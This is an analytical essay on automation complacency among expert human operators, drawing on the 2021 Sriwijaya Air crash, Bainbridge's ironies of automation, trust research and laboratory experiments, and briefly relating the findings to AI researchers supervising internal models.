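# Automation complacency among expert operators, and what it suggests about AI researchers supervising internal models

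## What automation complacency is and how it is measured

Automation complacency occurs when a person supervising an automated system checks it less than its risk of failure warrants, and so misses a failure or notices it late. The term comes from aviation, where a fairly recent accident shows the pattern in an experienced crew.

On 9 January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 left Jakarta under a captain with more than 17,900 flying hours, about half of them on the 737. Less than five minutes later it hit the Java Sea, and all 62 people on board died. During a right turn in the climb, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, pulled back the left thrust lever, while friction in a cable held the right lever at climb power. The left engine eventually fell to 34 per cent power while the right stayed at about 92, according to the South China Morning Post. The uneven thrust rolled the aircraft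 left. The autopilot countered the roll, which kept the control wheel turned right when it should have returned to neutral, FlightGlobal reported. Over about 83 seconds the aircraft went from a 20-degree right bank to a 37-degree left bank, and neither pilot appears to have noticed until an alarm sounded. The captain then turned the wheel left, probably because he thought from its position that the aircraft had banked too far right. This steepened the roll, and the aircraft dived.

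The Indonesian accident investigators, KNKT, said the pilots could have looked at the engine readings, the lever positions and the roll angle. Aviacionline, in *Pilot Error the Main Cause of the Sriwijaya Air Crash*, quotes their conclusion that the crew had "sufficient time to monitor the thrust lever asymmetry". According to AviationPros, in *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash*, the investigators attributed the crew's failure to do so to "pilot automation complacency" and to confirmation bias, in this case the belief that the aircraft was still turning right as the crew had commanded.

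Definitions of complacency differ on whether it is a state of mind or a way of behaving. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from flight crews, defines it as self-satisfaction resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Gawron's (2019) review of the research, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, opens with this definition. Later researchers mostly define complacency by behaviour, as monitoring an automated system less often than some standard requires, so that performance suffers. This definition doesn't specify who sets the standard, but it is easier to work with than one based on a state of mind, because flight recorders log pilots' control inputs.

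### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the crew's work supervisory control, in which a person sets a goal for a machine, watches it work toward that goal and steps in when needed. The captain entered an altitude, and the autopilot and autothrottle moved the controls.

How much of the task the machine does is the degree of automation. Kaber and Endsley proposed a ten-level scale for it in 1997, which Gawron reproduces. They split a task into four functions and assigned each one to the person, the computer or both. Five of the ten levels give the idea:

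| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

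"Supervisory control" has a narrower meaning on this scale than in ordinary engineering use. It is the last level before full automation, where the person's only remaining role is to help with monitoring. A person at this level gets no practice at devising or choosing actions, yet must do both quickly if monitoring reveals a fault.

Kaber and Endsley described people in this position as "out of the loop", meaning that they have become less ready to intervene. Such people fail to notice changes, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing and let their manual skills decay. Complacency is only the excess trust, so a conscientious monitor can be out of the loop without being complacent. For example, a pilot who has read every gauge on schedule for ten years may still fly badly by hand.

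Mode confusion is a mismatch between the state an automated system is in and the state its operator believes it is in. Suppose an autopilot panel uses the same knob to set a descent either as an angle or as a rate. A pilot who has the wrong setting in mind will get a descent he did not intend, and checking the number he dialled will not reveal the mistake. The Sriwijaya captain's last turn of the wheel seems to have had a similar cause. He saw the wheel turned to the right and inferred that the plane was banking right, but the autopilot was holding the wheel to the right to counter a left bank.

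Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An autothrottle that is reliable on most flights should not be trusted when a cable sticks. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Misuse can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Gawron describes experiments in which Riley found both misuse and disuse. Undergraduates could hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid that was right either 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Only 35 per cent used it under normal conditions and 50 per cent under high workload, and the proportion did not drop after the aid failed. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the aid throughout the period when it was failing.

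### Neighbouring errors and rival explanations

Automation bias means giving an automated system's advice more weight than the other available evidence justifies. It is a fault in deciding, whereas complacency is a fault in watching, though one often leads to the other. The resulting errors come in two forms. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a doctor signs a dangerous order because the hospital program that checks for dangerous drug combinations gave no warning. A commission error is acting on wrong advice against other evidence, as when a doctor cancels a drug the patient needs because the program warned of a conflict that the patient's chart rules out.

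Researchers draw the line between complacency and automation bias differently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) examines how people respond to an aid's first failure after a run of correct performance. It holds that incorrect advice triggers automation bias and missing advice reflects complacency, which comes close to pairing bias with commission errors and complacency with omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, attributes both kinds of error to automation bias, and argues that bias and complacency overlap and can be explained by one model of attention. The doctor who signs the unflagged order shows this overlap, since he has skipped a check and also treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the order was safe. Because the terms are used loosely,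 a reader comparing two studies should first look at which errors each one counted.

Not every missed failure is a case of complacency. A tired operator may look at the right gauge at the right time and take nothing in, and attention drifts in rested people too. Casner and Schooler asked pilots to monitor a flight and found that they missed 25 per cent of the altitude crossings they were meant to catch. Asked at intervals what they were thinking about, the pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time, according to UC Santa Barbara. Casner and Schooler's paper, *Vigilance Impossible*, also points to the radio calls and checklists that interrupt a monitoring pilot, and to evidence that such brief interruptions also cause misses. A pilot who is interrupted or whose mind wanders can miss an altitude without trusting the autopilot too much.

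Distraction is the hardest of these rival explanations to separate from complacency. Jones and Endsley reviewed 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in the NASA reporting system and found that crews most commonly lost track of their situation because they failed to monitor it. According to Gawron, the most frequent reason for this failure was distraction by another task, which Jones and Endsley counted separately from over-reliance on automation. Yet Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs under just these conditions, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The Sriwijaya pilots had a routine checklist to run and two altitude instructions to follow while the levers drifted apart, although KNKT judged that none of this should have kept them from watching the flight path. Incident reports seldom contain the information needed to choose between the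 two labels, which is whether a pilot busy with a checklist would have looked up if he had thought the autothrottle was unreliable.

A poorly trained operator may not understand what he sees, or may understand it but be unable to respond. KNKT found that Sriwijaya Air gave its pilots inadequate training in upset recovery, the skill of righting an aircraft that has rolled or pitched away from its intended position. That finding is relevant to the last half-minute of the flight, after the alarm, but does little to explain why neither pilot noticed the levers before the alarm. Poor training and complacency also have different remedies. More upset training should improve recoveries, but Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both naive and expert participants and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

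Alarm overload has nearly the opposite cause to complacency. Operators who face a stream of mostly false or trivial alarms learn to distrust them, stop responding, and eventually ignore one that matters. A complacent operator trusts the machine and takes the absence of an alarm as a sign that it is working.

### Three measures and why they disagree

The most direct way to measure complacency is to count missed failures. Experimenters plant faults in an automated task, record how many the operators catch and how fast, and compare the results with those of people doing the same task by hand. This measures the outcome that matters, but dependable machines rarely fail, so an experiment with a realistic failure rate yields very few observations per person, and an operator who never checks has a perfect record until something breaks. A count of misses also doesn't identify their cause, as Casner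 and Schooler's daydreaming pilots show.

Researchers also use eye trackers or logs of which displays people open to record how often operators check raw information, such as engine gauges, instead of relying on what the automation reports. Infrequent checking is complacency only when the situation called for more, and Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that investigators tend not to establish how much was called for. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator can follow a sensible plan for checking the displays and still be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs.

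A rough standard comes from comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the machine has failed since the last check, *L* the loss if nobody catches the failure, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check reliably catches the fault, it is worth making when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes one minute and the machine fails in one interval out of 10,000. Checking every interval then takes an average of 10,000 minutes, or roughly four working weeks, for each failure. This is worthwhile only if missing a failure would be worse than losing that much time. A clerk who supervises a spreadsheet could therefore reasonably check less often, but a pilot could not.

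More elaborate standards can disagree with the simple inequality above. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* defines a cost function for how people divide their attention in a simulated flight with several tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the best sampling strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas in the inequality, reliability makes a large difference to how often one should look. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation scored worse on the cost function. So a finding of complacency depends in part on the cost function the researcher chose.

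Questionnaires are the easiest measure to use. Some ask about trust in a particular system, others about a person's general tendency towards complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built the best-known scale of general complacency in the early 1990s from the answers of 139 undergraduates. One of its items asks whether cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. Gawron describes a 2001 test of the scale by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. High scorers did worse at both the monitoring and the manual tracking, and scores on the scale correlated at 0.709 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. This suggests to me that the scale may well measure general inattentiveness as well as complacency.

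The same person can score high on one of the three measures and low on another. An air traffic controller who distrusts a conflict detector may still seldom check it because something else on the screen is more urgent. Company rules may also lead an operator to check a machine on schedule despite trusting it completely. Even people who look at the automation may not notice a fault. When experimenters moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, people still missed its failures. Stated trust is therefore weak evidence about checking, and a record of checks is incomplete evidence about whether the person would catch a fault.

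### What "expert" can mean

Whether experts escape complacency depends on what makes them experts. A person may be skilled at the underlying task, such as flying by hand. They may have long experience with the particular machine, including how it usually behaves and its faults. Or their employer may trust them enough to give them authority over the machine and not interfere with their decisions. The Sriwijaya captain was an expert in all three senses. He began his career in the air force, had some 9,000 hours on the 737 and commanded the aircraft.

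These qualities need not have the same effect. An operator skilled at the task knows what normal readings look like and may be more confident, which seems to protect against complacency. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on health-care safety, cites research in which users who were confident in their own decisions were less prone to automation bias. Experience with the machine can have the opposite effect. The same article attributes over-reliance to how reliable a specific technology has seemed to its user in the past, and reports that people become less likely to question it once they perceive it as about 70 per cent reliable. If so, a thousand hours with a machine would make an operator less watchful unless it failed during some of them. An employer's trust has no obvious effect on where anyone looks, but it can mean that no colleague is checking as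 well.

Most studies vary only one of these, usually skill, by comparing students or other novices with trained professionals. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts are also susceptible is best supported for that comparison. It is weaker evidence about people who know one machine very well, or whose employer has stopped reviewing their work.

The question arises for AI developers because their own staff supervise powerful internal models, which are AI models that employees use in their work, often before or without public release. Many of the researchers among them are experts in all these senses, and one argument for regarding internal use as low risk is that employers trust these researchers.

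## Why skilled people stop checking reliable machines

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that a more advanced control system may depend more heavily on its human operator, because automation takes away the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder. The paper is about process plants, where operators control flows and temperatures from a control room, and many accounts of why people supervise machines badly start from it.

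### What automation leaves people to do

The argument begins with the designer, who thinks of the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much as he can. The operator gets whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Parasuraman and Riley later called it automation "abuse" when designers automate functions without regard to the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. They thought this could promote both misuse and disuse.

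The leftovers generally include watching that the automation works, and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it doesn't.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. After a long time watching an automatic controller, an expert may perform like a novice. If the output swings after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. He also usually takes over because something is wrong, when the process needs unusual actions and an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average.

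The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

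An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants manually might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching and must act at once has very little information to go on.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators don't monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. The Sriwijaya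 autopilot did something similar when it countered the roll from the uneven thrust.

Bainbridge's last argument is that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The computer can make a fully specified decision faster than the person can, using more factors and more exact criteria, so he can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and he has little basis for doing so if the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough.

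Much of this is inferred from little data, and the premise about vigilance is the easiest to challenge. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary on attention research, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. That is broadly consistent with Bainbridge's claim, but the phrase "humanly impossible" still seems too strong, because people who can't attend perfectly may still attend fairly well. Casner and Schooler's pilots caught three-quarters of their altitude crossings, although these come up far more often than faults do. A designer who needs every fault caught still shouldn't rely on a person to catch them.

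Skilled operators don't always give up control willingly. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill to operators, since knowing they can take over makes the job tolerable and gives them some standing among their colleagues. She described a job that consists only of monitoring as "very boring but very responsible".

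Bainbridge explains well why takeovers go badly, but says less about why an alert, capable operator gradually looks less at the display in front of him.

### How a clean record reduces checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey use a model based on attention to explain why people stop checking reliable machines. People with several tasks have to divide their attention among them, and a dependable automated task is the easiest one to neglect. How much they neglect it depends on the person, the situation and the machine, through factors such as their attitude to technology, how busy they are and how reliable the machine has been.

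The model includes a feedback loop in which experience without errors leads to less checking. Suppose an operator monitors an automatic pump controller while also answering the phone. When a call comes in, he skips a check of the pump. Nothing goes wrong and the caller gets an answer sooner, so he is a little readier to skip the check next time. Noticing a failure will break the habit, at least for a while, but a reliable machine seldom fails, and a failure he misses seems to him like another run without errors.

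This loop suggests why simple practice doesn't protect experts. If practice means more hours with a machine that keeps working, it strengthens the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They found complacency in both naive and expert participants, but that doesn't show it is equally strong in both. The result for "simple practice" also leaves open whether practice with planted faults would help. Bainbridge warned against one version of that remedy, making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it.

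The claim about workload is less certain, because busy operators evidently do not always leave more to the machine. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which operators let the computer assign most of the tasks when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This looks like the opposite of complacency under load, but the two findings can both be true. Sinaiko's operators were choosing who should do a job, while Parasuraman and Manzey were asking how well people watch a job the machine is already doing.

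Operators may also shift their attention from an automated task to something useful. In a 1981 study that Bainbridge describes, Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot reported planning in less depth in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but planning more in an aircraft emergency. The researchers suggested that in an emergency the autopilot freed the pilots to think about other things.

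Bainbridge describes operators who stop checking because nothing happens on the display, whereas in Parasuraman and Manzey's model they stop because other tasks take their attention. Relieving operators of those tasks would help with the competition for attention, but might make it even harder to keep watching a display where nothing happens.

### Trust as a guide to reliance

Trust partly determines what people pay attention to. In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, adapted from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it.

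Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because he has no time to set it up or is confident he can do the job himself.

Lee and See point out that trust replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. The human monitor Bainbridge describes is in this position because he can't follow the computer's decisions as it makes them. He has to trust the computer to some extent, and it matters a good deal what he bases that trust on.

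Trust in a machine can rest on its performance so far, on its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), or on the purpose its designers built it for. A pharmacist who trusts a dose calculator because it has always been right is relying on performance alone. A colleague who knows the calculator's formula can predict that it will go wrong for patients with failing kidneys. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite fragile when it has only one of these bases and quite stable when it has several.

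Operators can use a machine for years and see how well it performs without learning how it works. Lee and See describe a study by Zuboff of operators adapting to new technology, in which trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on faith. Riley found that pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Both results are evidence against the idea that professionals are naturally more suspicious of their machines, though neither shows that the experienced group trusted too much. The pilots may have had better reasons for their trust.

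Trust that is right on average can still be wrong in a particular case. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" to mean how closely it follows particular functions and moments. Suppose an autopilot holds altitude almost perfectly but handles one rare kind of approach badly. A pilot who always trusts the autopilot according to its average performance will trust it slightly too little for most of the flight and far too much on that approach.

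People who trust machines readily don't always monitor them badly. Lee and See report a 1993 result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that surprised researchers. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants with high scores for complacency detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. In Prinzel's 2001 study, high scorers did worse. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but only as a possibility to investigate. Because these results conflict, an employer would have little reason to select operators by their scores.

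### How much checking is enough

Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to any such decline in checking. Operators are complacent only if they check less often than is optimal. People who supervise a very reliable machine should check it rarely, so they will miss an occasional failure.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates what this standard requires. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of failures, and a missed failure costs 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. The earlier inequality, *pL* > *c*, assumed that a check always catches the fault. If it does so only with probability *d*, checking pays when

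*pdL* > *c*.

With these figures, checking is worthwhile if *p* × 0.8 × 3,000 is greater than 2, which is true when *p*, the probability of a failure, is greater than 1 in 1,200.

The operator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from the machine's record. Suppose he starts with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After he has verified *n* runs as clean, his estimate of the chance that the next run will fail is 1/(*n* + 2).

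| Verified clean runs | Estimated chance of failure | Expected saving from a check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1,200 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 200 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 120 | 1 in 122 | about 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1,198 | 1 in 1,200 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1 in 5,002 | about half a minute | 2 minutes |

He reaches the threshold after 1,198 verified clean runs. If he stops checking after that, he is acting on good evidence.

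Suppose the operator checked only a tenth of those runs, or about 120. The justified estimate is then about 1 in 122, and the expected benefit of a check is still nearly ten times the effort it takes. This assumes that checks catch every failure. If they catch only 80 per cent, the estimate is about 1 in 98. But the operator remembers about 1,200 runs without trouble, and the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model depends on that impression. If he checks one run in ten, he would need nearly 12,000 runs to collect the evidence he thinks he already has.

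Unchecked runs still give some evidence that a machine is reliable if its failures eventually come to light. A dispatcher who sends a van to the wrong address will hear about it by the evening, so a week without complaints is good evidence that his routing software works. An error in a set of accounts may stay hidden for months, so a week without complaints is very weak evidence that the accounts are right. Old evidence also loses value when the machine changes, because after a software update an operator may be supervising something he has never tested.

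The result also depends on whose losses count. If the operator loses only a tenth of the 3,000 minutes himself, checking stops being worth his time when the estimate falls to 1 in 120, after 118 clean runs. His employer would want him to keep checking for more than a thousand runs after that, so he is complacent by his employer's standard even though he is behaving sensibly by his own.

By the same arithmetic, an operator who missed a failure may not have been at fault. If the machine really does fail once in 2,000 runs, someone who never checks it loses an average of 1.5 minutes per run. Someone who checks every time loses an average of 2.3 minutes, 2 on the check and 0.3 from failures the check misses. Never checking is therefore the better policy, even though it means missing every failure. An investigator who looks only at the failed run will find that the operator didn't check it, and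 in hindsight that will look like negligence.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes a broader view of such departures from routine. Starting from Bainbridge, it criticises human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, for treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the field's usual remedies, such as training and procedures, would work without that variation. An operator who checks a pump less often while it runs smoothly, and more often when it starts to sound odd, is varying his behaviour usefully. But an operator who has verified 120 runs and thinks he has seen 1,200 also believes he is doing this.

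### Whether complacency explains anything

A more basic criticism is that "complacency" only redescribes the failures it is supposed to explain. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea about the mind that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into things researchers can measure, that no observation can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

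The first two charges are easy to see in an accident report. If the only sign that a crew was complacent is that they missed the thrust levers, calling them complacent only repeats that they missed them. And if the crew had caught the problem, nobody would have looked for complacency, so the explanation is never tested against a case that could prove it wrong.

Examples of the third charge are easy to find. Aerossurance lists safety reports that mention complacency in connection with a police helicopter crew who flew on into worsening conditions at night, a pilot who miscalculated his take-off performance, business pilots who skipped their flight-control checks, and an organisation whose soldier died while sports parachuting. Some investigators use the word without defining it. These cases can't all involve excessive trust in automation, because a parachuting club has very little automation.

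Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this and related criticism in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust. They pointed to a large body of experiments and said that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own reports, with computational models as a supplement. They argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that experiments can falsify claims about them.

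The reply works well for trust, which an experimenter can measure before anything goes wrong, but less well for complacency. If Lee and See are right that trust does not fully determine reliance, a high trust score doesn't show that someone checked too little. Complacency needs its own measure, which can't be whether the person missed a failure.

Computer simulation offers some help here, because building one requires stating a mechanism that can turn out to be wrong. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulation built from networks of simple connected units. The simulation accounted for the basic complacency effect, the influence of task complexity, the effect of periodically returning control to the operator, and the effect of varying the automation's reliability, which Parasuraman and colleagues had studied in a 1993 monitoring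 experiment. This counts against the claim that complacency is too vague to model. But the findings were already known, and accounting for them is an easier test than predicting new ones.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Researchers who define complacency as checking less than a stated standard requires have largely done this. To answer Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism fully, these researchers would also need results from tests that could have contradicted their claims.

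To test whether low checking explains missed faults, researchers first need a record of how often people checked before any failure, with the optimal rate set in advance. People who check below that rate should miss more planted faults than equally skilled people who meet it. If they catch just as many, low checking does not explain the misses. Eye tracking would help identify people who looked at a fault but failed to take it in, since their problem was not a lack of checking.

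Experimenters would also need to distinguish complacency from sensible learning. They could give one group a long run without failures on a machine and another group a run with several failures, then move both to a new machine and tell them its true failure rate. If participants went only by the odds, both groups would now check equally often. If the group that saw no failures still checks less, and misses more as a result, its experience has affected its checking in a way the odds don't justify. The test works only if participants believe the stated rate.

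Unverified runs allow a more exact test of the feedback loop. Suppose two groups each verify 120 clean runs, and one group also sits through 1,080 unverified runs in which a failure would leave no visible sign. Both groups have the same evidence, so on the uniform prior both should put the chance of failure at about 1 in 122. If the second group then checks less than the first, it has wrongly counted the unverified runs as successes. If both groups check equally often, the loop does not work as described, at least for hidden failures.

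To answer the charge of overgeneralisation, researchers need to test under what conditions complacency stops. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for attention, so people should miss fewer faults when they have only the automated task to watch. If they miss just as many, the cause is more likely to be the limit on vigilance that Bainbridge described, and calling it complacency would stretch the word in the way Dekker and Hollnagel complained about.

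## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and decision aids

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people still overlook an automated system's failures when they have nothing else to do. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

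The researchers defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with variable reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliability varied.

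The single-task result shows that people could see the faults and knew what to look for, so poor displays or instructions can't explain the misses in the multitask version. It also supports Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based account. It doesn't show that people can watch indefinitely, because half an hour with regular malfunctions is much easier than a long shift on which nothing happens, the case Bainbridge worried about.

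People can miss many failures when reliability is constant. Lee and See describe a result from the same three researchers in which even the better group missed nearly half of the failures.

Some participants in the constant condition used automation that performed consistently poorly. If they did as badly as the others in that condition, the result is hard to reconcile with the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, because frequent failures should have reminded them to check. Perhaps people check more when a machine's behaviour changes, whatever its average reliability.

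Reliability also seems to affect monitoring, at least at the levels found in real equipment. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and displays that demanded more thought made the impairment worse. Monitoring also declined as participants gained experience of the system. Three sessions is much less experience than an expert operator has, but this is evidence that experience with a machine can make people worse at supervising it.

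### Following an aid that is sometimes wrong

An automated aid can mislead people as well as fail to alert them. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error in 80 undergraduates. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

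The researchers told the aided group that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The aided participants made omission errors on an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while people without the aid missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. The aided participants also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 per cent. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 per cent, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59 per cent.

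Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. The full scores are less alarming because the aided group did better overall. The table's first and last rows are Skitka's averages, and the middle row is the difference between them.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
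|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how bad the aid would have to be before people did better without it. Correct advice gained about 0.13 of a correct response per event, and a faulty aid lost about 0.52. If *q* is the share of events on which the aid is faulty, it helps as long as

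0.13(1 − *q*) > 0.52*q*,

which is true when *q* is below about 0.2. The aid in the experiment was faulty on 12 events in 100, so by this count it was worth having. The estimate assumes that people would follow a worse aid just as readily, and that all events matter equally. If a response lost to a faulty aid cost more than about 1.8 times as much as a response gained from correct advice was worth, this aid would have done more harm than good.

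On average, the participants estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. Yet most of them followed wrong instructions while accurate gauges were on the same screen. Asking them how much they trusted the aid would have given a misleading picture of how they used it.

Whether people felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" was a better predictor of errors. Those who agreed that it did made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Those who estimated that the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. In the text, Skitka interprets this to mean that people who trusted the aid more made fewer errors, but the correlations in the accompanying table indicate the opposite. The estimates may also be a poor measure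 of trust, since people who caught a bad instruction had one more to count.

The aided group stopped doing some of the monitoring, but they tracked no better than the others and found the experiment just as difficult. This doesn't fit the attention account very well. If people neglect the gauges because they are busy with the joystick, an aid that watches the gauges should improve their tracking.

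### The lumberjack effect

Skitka's experiment compared having an aid with having none, but designers usually must decide how much of a task to automate. Many researchers divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hospital equipment could draw attention to a patient's abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The degree of automation rises as a machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

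A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It found that more automation improved performance when the machine worked and worsened it when the machine failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, treating two conditions as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

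τ = (*C* − *D*) / *N*,

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and *N* is the number of pairs. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
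| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

A tau of −0.34 describes how consistently performance worsened as automation increased, not a 34 per cent fall in performance. A small loss can be just as consistent as a large one, so a designer can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how far performance would fall if the automation broke down.

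Performance after a breakdown seemed to fall most sharply when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Automation crosses the boundary even if it only recommends an action, because the recommendation relieves the person of some of the choice. The suggested explanation is that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better and are more prepared to take over.

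The figure of −0.90 has a weaker basis than it appears. Judging by the separate results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and both came from the same research group. Two experiments from one group are not enough to support a design rule, though the boundary may well be real.

The meta-analysis also provides less evidence about complacency than its name for the effect might suggest. It defined "failure" as a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. This tests whether they can take over, and someone who noticed the breakdown immediately could still do badly. It counted omission and commission errors under situation awareness, which was worse with more automation in five experiments, no different in four and better in two.

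Machines that give wrong answers may be more dangerous than machines that stop working. In another process-control simulation, researchers gave people an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then removed it for one group and made it give wrong answers for another. Diagnostic accuracy fell much more in the group with the faulty aid. The group without an aid knew they had to work out the answer themselves.

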